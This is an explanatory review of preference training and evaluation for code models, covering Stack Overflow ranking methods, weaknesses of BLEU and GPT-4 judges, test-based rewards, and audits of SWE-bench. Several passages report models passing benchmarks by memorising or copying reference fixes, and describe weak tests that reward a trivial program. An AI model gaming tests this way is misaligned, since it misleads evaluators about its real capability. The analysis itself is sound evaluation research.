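The equation may be a misprint. The paper's appendix also inverts the ratio in DPO's reward, then gives it correctly in the next equation. The large improvement in results makes it less likely that training ran backwards, although the fine-tuning loss on the top answer could alone have produced some of it. Rescaling the scores to positive values would remove the problem.

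### Retrieval against outdated code

Yang and colleagues added the retrieval stage to counter outdated answers. They chose a search model from an earlier system, DocPrompting, covering 35,763 functions from Python libraries. The search model selects the most similar question from the StaCCQA question bank, and the answering model receives that question and an answer to it before writing its own.

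Retrieval selects questions by similarity, not date. The question bank comes from the same Stack Overflow data as the training set, so a question about fetching a web address could easily bring back another Python 2 answer. Retrieval helps only if the similar thread contains newer code.

The paper's example of retrieval is not encouraging. A user of Python 2.6 wants to suppress a warning about an unverified connection and reports that calling `urllib3.disable_warnings()` changed nothing. MupPCQA recommends the same call with and without retrieval. With retrieval, it also suggests installing `urllib3` and supplying a trusted certificate. ChatGPT instead disables the warning in the copy of `urllib3` bundled inside Requests, the copy named in the user's error message. The paper prints a question about Angular 2, a JavaScript framework, as the accepted solution, so the example has no usable reference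 answer.

Another example treats a less popular solution as an outdated one. A user asks for a Python scheduler similar to cron, the Unix tool that runs jobs at set times. Code Llama combines the croniter library with Python's built-in `sched` module, and ALMupQA recommends the APScheduler library. The researchers use `sched` as an example of outdated code, but the only reason they give is that people use it less often now. They also note that it is part of Python's standard library. A rule that treats less popular code as obsolete would push a model away from valid answers.

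### The reported results

Yang and colleagues compared ALMupQA with general and programming models, all now superseded. The table shows some of the results. It includes BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also used. It also includes CHRF, which counts shared character sequences, and CodeBERTScore, a version of BERTScore for code.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | CHRF | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore-F |
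|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, the base model | 11.86 | 16.32 | 35.08 | 70.10 | 47.05 |
| Code Llama 13B | 13.56 | 18.32 | 38.68 | 78.13 | 52.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.29 | 19.24 | 39.10 | 78.90 | 52.95 |
| GPT-4 | 13.04 | 17.74 | 35.43 | 78.23 | 46.82 |
| ALMupQA 7B | 22.86 | 25.48 | 40.58 | 84.14 | 63.53 |

BLEU rose by 11 points, a 93% increase over the base model's score, but the abstract reports this as an improvement of nearly 11%. The 20% improvement it reports in BERTScore is a relative increase, equal to 14 points.

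ALMupQA had an advantage over the other models because it was trained to write like Stack Overflow users, and the test compared its answers with those written by such users. In a separate test, the researchers did give most of the other models a retrieved example. GPT-4's BLEU rose from 13.04 to 14.73, but GPT-3.5's fell from 15.29 to 14.50, and the scores of the other three closed models also fell. That test did not include the base model.

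To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | BLEU | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.86 | 84.14 | 63.53 |
| Without the first fine-tuning | 21.30 | 76.15 | 57.73 |
| Without the ranking stage | 14.62 | 80.41 | 53.85 |
| Without the bias score | 22.16 | 83.34 | 62.83 |
| Without the vote score | 21.01 | 78.06 | 49.87 |
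| Without the content score | 21.56 | 82.54 | 62.13 |
| Without retrieval | 21.66 | 81.82 | 62.53 |

The ranking stage accounts for most of the gain in BLEU, but that stage also includes fine-tuning on the top answer. The researchers didn't test the ranking loss and the fine-tuning loss separately, so the model could have gained mainly by imitating popular answers. Removing the bias score doesn't test the value of the asker's choice, because it only reduces the weight of votes relative to content.

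Several figures in this table are doubtful. In the row without the vote score, the values for BERTScore and both versions of CodeBERTScore are identical to those of GPT-NeoX, an unrelated model in the main results, which looks like a copying error. The 2025 paper relies on this row for its claim that the vote score matters much more for code than for text. In the rows without the bias score and without the content score, all twelve differences from the full method, six in each row, are exact multiples of 0.1. The scores have two decimal places, so separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and the papers don't explain it.

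The results also can't show which way of combining the scores is better. The 2025 paper reports the same figures for MupPCQA as the 2024 paper does for ALMupQA, to the second decimal place. Yet the papers describe different objectives and name different reward models for the content score, so at least one description probably doesn't match the experiment.

### Why word overlap penalises valid answers

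An overlap metric compares a generated answer with a reference. If the reference uses `urllib.request`, an answer that uses Requests shares few of its words and scores poorly, even though both programs fetch the page.

BLEU is a clear example of the problem. It calculates the share of the generated text's token sequences that also appear in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference.

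The next table uses the `urllib.request` code as the reference. Code is split into tokens at spaces and punctuation, except that the quoted address counts as one token. The accepted answer's import line is corrected to `import urllib`.

| Generated code | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | BLEU | Works in Python 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 | yes |
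| Old `urllib` | 9 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 30 | no |

The code that fails gets 30 out of 100, and the code that works gets 0 because it shares no four-token sequence with the reference. Some versions of BLEU replace zeros with small numbers, and real answers include explanations that would narrow the gap. But BLEU can't detect that the higher-scoring program doesn't run.

BERTScore and CodeBERTScore can match different words that have related meanings, so they should penalise the Requests answer less. But they still measure closeness to one reference, so code that differs from the reference only by a wrong function name can score much higher than a valid answer that takes a different approach.

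Using several references would reduce the penalty, and StaCCQA has at least two answers to every question. The Requests answer would match well if it were among the references. An outdated or broken answer among them would also match well, unless somebody had checked the references first.

In Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's check of 100 questions, the word-overlap score ROUGE-1 was usually better than their reward models at finding useful answers. A text that shares many words with a human answer is at least likely to address the same topic.

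Using a single reference answer may also explain some of MupPCQA's reported failures, which the 2025 paper attributes to vague questions, too little context or too much. One of the examples is a clear question about how to find the installed version of a package. At least three commands answer it: `pip show`, `pip list` and `pip freeze`. The researchers don't specify how they judged these cases. If they measured overlap with the reference, they could have counted a valid command as a failure because the reference used another one.

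### What the LLM judge preferred

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. ALMupQA averaged 7.54, GPT-3.5 7.51 and Code Llama 7.43. ALMupQA's average was only 0.11 higher than that of Code Llama, its base model, although its BLEU score was nearly double. The 2024 paper doesn't report how many answers GPT-4 graded or how much the grades varied. The 2025 paper omits the averages and emphasises that MupPCQA received more tens than the other models.

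Across individual answers, the overlap metrics barely correlated with the judge's grades. The chart of correlations has a scale from −0.15 to 0.15, and CHRF's correlation was negative on two of the three measures. Even a correlation of 0.15 would account for only about 2% of the variation in grades. The researchers conclude that accuracy and preference are not contradictory, but the metrics and the judge seem to have been measuring almost unrelated things.

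The judge could still be wrong. According to the 2024 paper, GPT-4 received a standard answer for comparison, but the prompt printed in the 2025 paper contains only the question and two responses. The procedure doesn't include running any code.

### A score of 10 for the wrong command

Both papers discuss a question about pip, the program that installs Python packages. The user asks how to reinstall the current version of a package in one step, and explains that `pip install -U` does nothing if the package is already up to date.

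Code Llama's answer recommends `--force-reinstall` and mentions `--upgrade` as a way to get a newer version. ALMupQA's answer recommends `pip install --upgrade`, then `pip install --upgrade-strategy=latest`, and says these options require pip 19.0 or later. GPT-4 scored the first answer 8 and the second 10.

The documentation supports Code Llama. According to pip's *Options that control the installation process*, `--force-reinstall` removes and reinstalls a package even if the version would stay the same, which is what the user wants. ALMupQA's answer has three errors:

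- In pip's manual, `-U` is the short form of `--upgrade`. The first command is therefore the one that the user has already tried without success.
- The documented strategies are `eager` and `only-if-needed`, and there is also an undocumented one called `to-satisfy-only`. The value `latest` doesn't exist, so the second command should fail. The strategy option also controls how pip upgrades other packages, such as dependencies, and has nothing to do with reinstalling the one named in the command.
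- The version requirement is wrong. A copy of pip's changelog from Safety CLI lists the strategy option among changes that apparently belong to pip 9, long before 19.0.

Yang and colleagues praise ALMupQA's answer as more detailed and accurate. They also write that both responses explain `--force-reinstall`, but the option does not appear in ALMupQA's response as printed. GPT-4 may have favored the extra options because its instructions were to reward detail. A judge that neither runs the command nor checks the documentation can mistake an incorrect option for useful information.

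This one example doesn't establish how often GPT-4 made such mistakes. The four examples in the papers aren't typical, since in those ALMupQA leads Code Llama by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 0.11 overall.

Stack Overflow's voters favored a better answer. In a November 2023 copy of the thread, the first answer has a score of 1,207 and combines `--upgrade` with `--force-reinstall` to reinstall the package whether or not a newer version exists.

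pip's developers found that `--force-reinstall`, the option in Code Llama's answer, installs the newest available version, which may not be the one the user already has. When they surveyed users about what it should do, 88 wanted it to keep the same version and 82 wanted an upgrade. The package of the user in this thread was already up to date, so both behaviours give the same result.

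## Ranking answers by meaning and popularity together

ALMupQA adds up its scores for each answer, so a large lead in votes can outweigh the other scores. SeAdpra, a February 2025 method with the same lead author, instead multiplies an answer's popularity by the relevance of its text to the question. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) presents it as a self-supervised, label-free way to train on ranked answers without paying anyone to label the order. However, popularity comes from readers' votes, which are also human judgements.

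### The distance between two answers

SeAdpra compares answers two at a time. For each attribute, it calculates a distance between answers *i* and *j*:

$$d_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \times |D_i - D_j|.$$

*G* is the gain, which is higher for an answer that does better on the attribute. *D* is the rank discount, which shrinks the further down the ranking an answer is. The idea comes from research on search engines, where a common discount is 1/log₂(1 + place). That gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The discount falls by 0.37 from first to second place but by only 0.04 from fourth to fifth, so the same difference in gain counts for much more near the top.

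SeAdpra calculates the semantic distance between two answers from their relevance, and the popularity distance from their votes, which it reduces as an answer ages. It then multiplies the two distances for each pair of answers and puts the results in a matrix.

The three answers to the URL question can serve as an example. Suppose a vote loses half its weight every three years, every vote is as old as its answer, and the count takes place in October 2023. The `urllib.request` answer keeps its 745 votes. The accepted `urllib` answer is seven years old, so its 586 votes shrink to 116, and the 12 votes for Requests shrink to 9. Dividing by 745 gives popularity gains of 1.00, 0.16 and 0.01. Suppose also that a model rates the relevance of `urllib.request` at 0.9, Requests at 0.8 and `urllib` at 0.6 (invented numbers). With the common discount and a separate ranking for each attribute, the distances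 are:

| Pair | Semantic distance | Popularity distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `urllib.request` and `urllib` | 0.150 | 0.311 | 0.047 |
| `urllib.request` and Requests | 0.037 | 0.494 | 0.018 |
| `urllib` and Requests | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.0005 |

The combined matrix contains each product twice, once for each order of the pair:

| | `urllib.request` | `urllib` | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
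| `urllib.request` | 0 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| `urllib` | 0.047 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Requests | 0.018 | 0.0005 | 0 |

### From the matrix to a ranking

SeAdpra ranks the answers using this matrix and trains the model towards the answer with the largest value. In the example, `urllib.request` and `urllib` share the largest entry, 0.047. Adding up each row separates them, giving 0.065 for `urllib.request`, 0.047 for `urllib` and 0.019 for Requests.

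However, a large row total doesn't reliably indicate a good answer, because an answer can also be far from the others by being bad. Suppose three answers have gains of 1, 0.95 and 0 on one attribute. The worst answer's row adds up to 0.62 and the best answer's to 0.52, because the worst is far from both of the others. The matrix therefore has to be combined with the underlying relevance and votes to show which end of the list is good. This matters most when a question has two good answers and one bad one.

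The paper illustrates the ranking with a question that has five answers. The fifth answer scores highest in the semantic matrix, and the third scores highest in the popularity matrix. In the combined matrix, the fifth answer ranks first by 0.038 to 0.037, which agrees with the label in the test data. The researchers use the example to argue that neither meaning nor popularity is enough alone. It also shows that the answer a model learns to imitate can score only slightly higher than one it learns to rank lower.

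### How the distances enter the loss

Training goes through the ranking in rounds, as in PRO. In each round, the loss rewards the model for favouring the best remaining answer and penalises it for favouring those ranked below. The distances weight these rewards and penalties, so a distant answer has more influence than a close one. PRO's temperature has a similar purpose, but it requires a reward model to measure how close two answers are.

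In the URL example, `urllib` is about two and a half times as far from `urllib.request` as Requests is, so the penalty is heavier for the outdated answer than for the valid one, as a developer would want.

This good result depends on the invented relevance ratings. If the model had rated `urllib` at 0.8 and Requests at 0.6, Requests would be more than six times as far from the top answer as `urllib`. An outdated answer about fetching a web address is still on topic, so its relevance score won't necessarily be lower. The age adjustment helps, but it only reduces the number of votes and can't identify code that has stopped working.

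### What multiplication assumes

A developer who adds the attributes together has to choose how much weight each one gets. ALMupQA's developers had to make this choice and didn't report it. Multiplying the attributes removes the choice, because doubling every semantic distance doubles every entry in the matrix and leaves the order unchanged.

A product is also zero whenever either distance is zero. If `urllib.request` and Requests are equally relevant, the combined distance between them is zero, however many more votes one of them has. When both answers are valid, this is an advantage over ranking by votes. But the broken `open` line is also on topic. If it gets the same relevance score as a working answer, the combined distance between them is zero too, even if hundreds of readers have voted for the working one.

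Multiplying distances also hides disagreement between the attributes. If answer A is far more relevant and far more popular than answer B, the two attributes agree on which ranks higher. Swapping the answers' votes makes the attributes disagree, but the popularity distance stays the same, and so does the product entered in the matrix.

A further assumption is that the same attributes matter everywhere. Li, Sclar and colleagues cast doubt on this with PrefPalette, a method that predicts the preferences of 45 Reddit communities. They found that scholarly communities favoured long and stimulating comments, support groups favoured empathy, and conflict-prone communities favoured sarcasm and directness. SeAdpra's developers acknowledge that they chose its attributes in advance and that someone would have to revise them by hand for a new field.

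### A data set and two new metrics

The developers built StaCoCoQA, a programming data set with 9,978,474 entries. They filter it by the popularity and clarity of questions and answers, so a larger training set has to include worse material. PRO's results improved with more data. SeAdpra was very sensitive to data quality, and the researchers conclude that it is better suited to good data than to large amounts of it. Filtering by popularity may be a reasonable way to remove poor answers, but it would also tend to remove recent or specialised answers that work but have had few readers.

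They also proposed two metrics. PrefHit compares a model's output with the human answers to the same question. The output scores a hit if the answer it most resembles is first in a reference ranking. PrefRecall uses more of the ranking, and is the same as PrefHit when there are only two answers.

The new metrics are meant to avoid repeated comparisons between models. Developers often compare models by win rate, the share of questions on which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. If they improve one model, they have to compare it with all the others again. PrefHit compares each model with a fixed set of human answers, so a new model needs only one evaluation.

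The main test has 276 questions, each with a reference ranking. People ranked the answers by hand or with help from AI, first by relevance and then by votes adjusted for age. Neither criterion requires running the code. SeAdpra uses the same two criteria in training, so the test favours it.

### The results on Stack Exchange

SeAdpra had the highest PrefHit of the methods in the table. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for its lead, calculated by treating each model's hits as an independent sample.

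| Method | PrefHit | SeAdpra's lead, in points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 20.3% | 16.3 | 8.9 to 23.7 |
| PRO | 30.3% | 6.3 | −1.5 to 14.2 |
| RRHF | 33.0% | 3.6 | −4.3 to 11.6 |
| SeAdpra | 36.6% | | |

SeAdpra's improvement over the untuned model is clear. Its lead over RRHF is ten questions, 101 hits to 91, and could easily be chance. Comparing the two question by question would be more precise, because both answered the same 276. Even then, the lead would pass the usual 5% threshold only if their results differed on at most 20 questions (at 20, SeAdpra would be ahead on 15 and RRHF on 5). Two models that each miss about two thirds of the questions probably differ on many more than 20.

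Another weakness of the comparison is that the developers tried various settings of SeAdpra on the same 276 questions and used the best score as the headline result. PrefHit ranged from 24.3% to 36.6% across these settings, a gap of 34 questions, which is more than three times the lead over RRHF. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it would on new questions, unless its competitors had just as many attempts. The developers could have avoided this by choosing the settings on a separate set of questions.

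RRHF also did better than PRO, by about seven or eight questions. That difference is too small to need an explanation, though RRHF's milder penalty might account for it. PRO's reported score of 30.25% is odd because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 276.

On eight other Stack Exchange topics, the paper reports a mean PrefHit of 34.3% for SeAdpra and 32.6% for PRO. The eight SeAdpra results average 34.6%, however, so its lead is 1.7 points using the reported mean or 2.0 using the recalculated one. Such a small lead would be more convincing if someone else had reproduced it, but no later paper appears to have reused or criticised the method.

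In *SMPRO*, Swetha, Meng and colleagues extend the idea of training on several ranked answers without hand-made labels to models that work with images. They object that existing versions of DPO use only one pair of answers per question, and often focus on lowering the rejected answer's score but neglect to raise the preferred answer's score.

### What the ablations add

SeAdpra's developers removed parts of the method in turn to see what each contributed. Removing the popularity distance lowered PrefHit the most. They conclude that popularity is extremely important in programming communities. But the reference rankings use votes, so a model trained without votes was bound to be at a disadvantage on PrefHit. The experiment doesn't show that popular answers were more likely to work.

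The evidence for the semantic part is weaker. Removing two components from one part of the loss, the semantic distance and the term that aligns the model with the best answer, raised PrefRecall but lowered the other metrics.

Changing the length of the ranked lists affected PRO's results but made little difference to SeAdpra's. SeAdpra did slightly better with odd numbers of answers than with even ones. The researchers leave this difference for later study, though it may well be noise in a test of this size.

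The researchers also varied the weight of the ranking comparisons in the loss. At weights above 0.05, PrefHit and BLEU rose and fell together, so the researchers argue that a developer can improve preference and accuracy at once. But PrefHit was highest at a weight of 0.01, where BLEU dropped sharply.

BLEU is a poor measure of code quality, so a low score doesn't prove that the answers were bad. But PrefHit can't detect a general decline in quality, because it only identifies which human answer is closest to the output, and one is always closest even when the output resembles none of them.

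The developers also checked whether preference training made a model less safe. They trained on harmless examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set that marks which of two responses is safer. Toxicity fell as PrefHit rose, and settled at 0.006 whichever training method they used. This is reassuring about offensive language, but toxicity scores don't measure whether an answer contains insecure code, such as code that turns off a certificate check.

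### Whether the top answer is the right target

According to the paper's limitations section, the researchers did not evaluate whether responses were coherent or factually correct. For a programming question, correctness includes whether a function exists and whether a command does what the answer claims. So the 36.6% figure doesn't measure how often SeAdpra's answers would have solved the problem.

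PrefHit can't replace that test because it has the same flaw as an overlap metric with a single reference. If the reference ranking puts `urllib.request` first, a correct program that uses Requests scores nothing, while a copy of the top answer with a misspelled function name probably counts as a hit.

The metric also penalises variety. Imagine a question with three valid solutions and a model that uses each of them a third of the time without ever making a mistake. Every answer works, but the expected PrefHit is 33%, the same as RRHF's result. The model could raise its score to 100% by always giving the top-ranked solution, and users who needed either of the others would be worse off. (Nothing in the paper suggests that RRHF's answers were all valid. The point is that a score of 33% is compatible with it.)

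There is a reasonable case for PrefHit as a narrow measure. If a developer wants a model to follow a community's favourite approach, and has already checked that its code runs, it is useful to know whether the output resembles the favourite answer. With a small change, the metric could suit questions with several solutions better by counting a hit whenever the closest human answer is any of the valid ones. Somebody would first have to establish which human answers were valid, and an output with a misspelled function would still pass.

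*PREF* (2025) evaluates preferences without comparing responses to a reference answer. A language model grades each response against a written guideline, which it adapts to what a particular user wants. Reminding the judge of the user's preference helped, but the explicit, weighted guideline helped more, and the gain held across four judge models. With such a guideline, a program that uses Requests needn't lose marks for differing from one that uses `urllib.request`, and the guideline could include the user's Python version.

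That approach still relies on a judge that reads code without running it. *PREF* also measures the judge's accuracy against target grades of 10 or 0, so the test has no middle grade for a response that works but isn't the kind the user asked for.

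## Running the code first, then choosing among programs that work

A judge that only reads code can miss errors, as GPT-4 did when it gave 10 out of 10 to a faulty pip command. A developer can instead run each program against tests that check whether it does what the task requires. Every program that passes counts as valid, and the developer uses preferences, if at all, only to choose among those programs.

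### A reward from tests

Reinforcement learning with test rewards replaces the reward model of RLHF with software that runs tests. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. A sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage, runs each program against the tests.
3. Each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
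4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
5. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and programs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the task is to write a Python 3 function, `fetch(url)`, that returns the text of a web page. The test starts a small web server on the same machine, calls `fetch` with the server's address, and checks the text. The model writes four programs:

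| What `fetch` uses | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `urllib.request.urlopen` | correct text | 1 | +1 |
| `requests.get` | correct text | 1 | +1 |
| `urllib.urlopen` | error, since Python 3 has no such function | 0 | −1 |
| `open` | error, since no local file has that name | 0 | −1 |

The two working programs earn the same reward, and training raises the probability of both. The 586 votes and the accept mark don't affect the reward for the old `urllib` code. In DPO, by contrast, a pair that ranked `urllib.request` above Requests would have lowered the probability of the Requests program. If all four programs had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

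However, equal rewards don't keep the two solutions equally common. If a model already writes `urllib.request` more often, training has more chances to reinforce it, so variety can still shrink.

### How tests go wrong

Programmers often avoid real network connections in tests. A test might replace `urllib.request.urlopen` with a stand-in that returns fixed text. A program that uses the Requests library never calls that function, so it would try to reach the real address and fail in a sandbox without internet access. It would also fail if Requests weren't installed there.

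Only one of the four programs now passes. Its advantage is +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Training therefore penalizes the working Requests program as much as the broken `open` line, which is the same fault preference pairs have.

Tests can also be too weak. If the test checks only that `fetch` returns some text, a program that always returns "hello" gets the full reward.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

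These faults are common even in tests that experts have checked. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before it was resolved, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. The fix must pass all the tests, some of which check that it works and others that it hasn't broken anything else.

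In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. One aim was to remove tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on a second review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one.

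They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, which is 82:

- In 49 problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the task didn't ask for.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 7 had other faults.

OpenAI's summary says that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had tests that reject correct solutions, but the explanation of the 7 miscellaneous cases is too brief to confirm this for them. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so they weren't a random sample. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, would be faulty. The best model was already passing 80.9%, so those 82 could account for most of the roughly 95 problems it failed.

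### A valid fix that fails

One of the audited problems concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. A user reported that it ignored type hints, which state what type of value a variable should hold. In the user's example, the variable `a` had the hint `str` (text) and a default value of `None`. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

The project's developers fixed this with a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the test file begins by importing it:

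`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

Suppose a model writes a function that reads the hints correctly and names it `read_type_hint`. The diagrams now show the type, so the fix solves the problem as asked. But the test file imports `get_annotation`, which Python can't find, so it stops with an import error before running the tests that would have checked the diagrams, and the fix fails.

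Adding `get_annotation` as a second name for the same function would prevent the import error. It would change nothing for the user, and the fix could still fail if the tests called the function with different arguments.

The audit's example of a test that checks too much comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

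Tests like these favour a model that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The tests were meant to accept any working fix, but in such cases they reward similarity to one reference answer, much as BLEU does.

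### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the total). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so both counts could be too low.

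The faults again included strict tests and missing requirements. OpenAI also counted prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, but at least 200 are broken, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memory could explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

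OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of cases unsolvable because of ambiguous issues or narrow tests. Some tests required the exact class names from the original code. This figure is lower than OpenAI's, which also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

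OpenAI explains that programmers wrote many of these tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the task leaves out. Tests written for a benchmark or for training could be fairer, but someone would have to try them on several valid solutions.

### Model judges and coding preferences

When several programs pass reliable tests, a developer needs other information to choose among them. In two data sets from 2024, that information came from language models.

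In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) collected four answers to each of 10,000 programming instructions from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on one of five preferences: following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. The readability instructions were mostly about comments and documentation, and the procedure didn't include running the code, so a broken program with helpful comments could get a 5 for readability.

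Training CodeLlama-7B on this data, first by fine-tuning and then with DPO, also raised its pass rate on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with tests. So teaching a model these preferences needn't make its code less correct, although the gain may have come from training on answers by stronger models. The improvement in style was large when GPT-3.5 graded the results and more modest when GPT-4 Turbo did.

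*Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from ALMupQA's) introduces CodeArena, a benchmark of 397 questions in 44 programming languages, based on real users' requests. Many of the questions don't suit automatic tests. Although the title refers to human preference, the judge is GPT-4o, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo in both orders to reduce position bias. In the paper's opening example, one model returns only code and another adds explanations and comments. The paper treats the second answer as the one people would prefer.

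### Votes from programmers in their editors

More direct evidence comes from people choosing between programs. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users of an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. While a user writes code, the extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other in random order. The user accepts one with a keyboard shortcut or ignores both and keeps typing.

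These votes come from people who need the code, which is an advantage over paid comparisons. But users vote before running anything, typically after 7 seconds. Fewer than 1% of the suggestions led to a vote, so the data cover only cases where a user liked at least one suggestion.

Chi and colleagues ranked ten models by these votes. The ranking had almost no correlation with those from three benchmarks that use fixed problems (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). Its rank correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, was 0.62.

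The tasks also differed, so these results don't show that people are indifferent to whether code passes tests. Algorithm problems, which are common in benchmarks, made up only 18% of the tasks in the editor. Switching from votes on algorithm problems to votes on web interfaces and server code substantially changed 28 of the 90 win rates between models. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only ten models. With that few, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so even 0.62 falls just short.

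Chi and colleagues point out that votes can also give credit for code that is slightly wrong but still useful, whereas a test suite gives it none. This helps programmers who can fix a small error in seconds, but it is riskier as a training signal because the vote doesn't record that the code needed fixing.

### Votes after running both programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets people run the code before they vote. A user enters a request, two unnamed models each write a program, and the site runs both. It shows the results only when both have finished, so a faster model gets no advantage. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code, then vote for either program, a tie or "both bad".

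The site collected over 14,000 conversations in five months. Removing those with fewer than two rounds or no executed code left 4,731 votes on ten models.

In one conversation, a user asked for an event planner and first tested whether its form accepted a date, a time and a link. In the next round, they called the design boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. A test could check the form, but the design request is a matter of taste.

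To measure agreement, Zhuo and colleagues asked two experienced programmers to judge 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the original votes. The programmers had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

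Two experts who had run the same programs still disagreed on about one comparison in six. The researchers found that the disagreements came mostly from how the experts used the programs. In many cases, both programs ran successfully but handled input or error messages differently, and each expert's view depended on what they had tried.

The "both bad" option distinguishes a pair of useless programs from a pair of good ones, but the researchers counted it as a tie both when they ranked the models and when they tested automatic judges.

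The ranking of models from these votes had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs with tests, and 0.68 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's coding section. Like the Copilot Arena results, these figures compare rankings of models, so they can't show how often people voted for a program that would have failed a test.

### Showing the results to a judge

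Zhuo and colleagues also asked 15 language models to predict the human votes, with and without the results of running the code. The models could choose the first program, the second or a tie.

| Judge | Code only | With results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The results improved accuracy for 13 of the 15 judges, though newer models have since replaced them all. Even the best judge agreed with the votes much less often than the experts did. For interactive programs, the judges saw only an initial screenshot, so they couldn't tell whether a button worked. Some of the gap may therefore come from this limited view, and some from differences in taste that no judge could predict.

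A single accuracy figure for a judge also mixes validity with preference. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of programming models, describes CodePrefBench, a benchmark that covers correctness, efficiency, security and human preference. Reporting a judge's accuracy on each separately would show whether it can identify working code or only code that people like.

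### What tests cannot settle

Some apparent preferences become testable once the question is more precise. If a user can't install packages, a sandbox without Requests is a fair test, and the Requests program should fail. A developer can measure speed with a timer. A test could catch the Java code that turns off certificate checks by setting up a server with an invalid certificate and requiring the program to refuse the connection.

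Running two programs that behave identically can't show which is easier to read. It also can't show whether an accompanying explanation would help a beginner, because the explanation isn't run. The choice between `urllib.request` and Requests depends on the rest of the user's project and on who will maintain it. When someone asks how to divide a large program into parts, there may be no code to run.

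CodeArena's developers divided their training data roughly this way. For algorithm questions, they checked candidate answers with tests that a model wrote. For other questions, a language model scored four candidates and picked the best. This approach uses tests where they work well, but a model can write faulty tests.

A developer could also combine the two signals in one reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda s & \text{if the program passes every test},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

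Here *s* is a preference score between 0 and 1, and λ controls how much it matters. Unlike in a weighted sum, a failing program can never rank above a passing one, however high its *s*.

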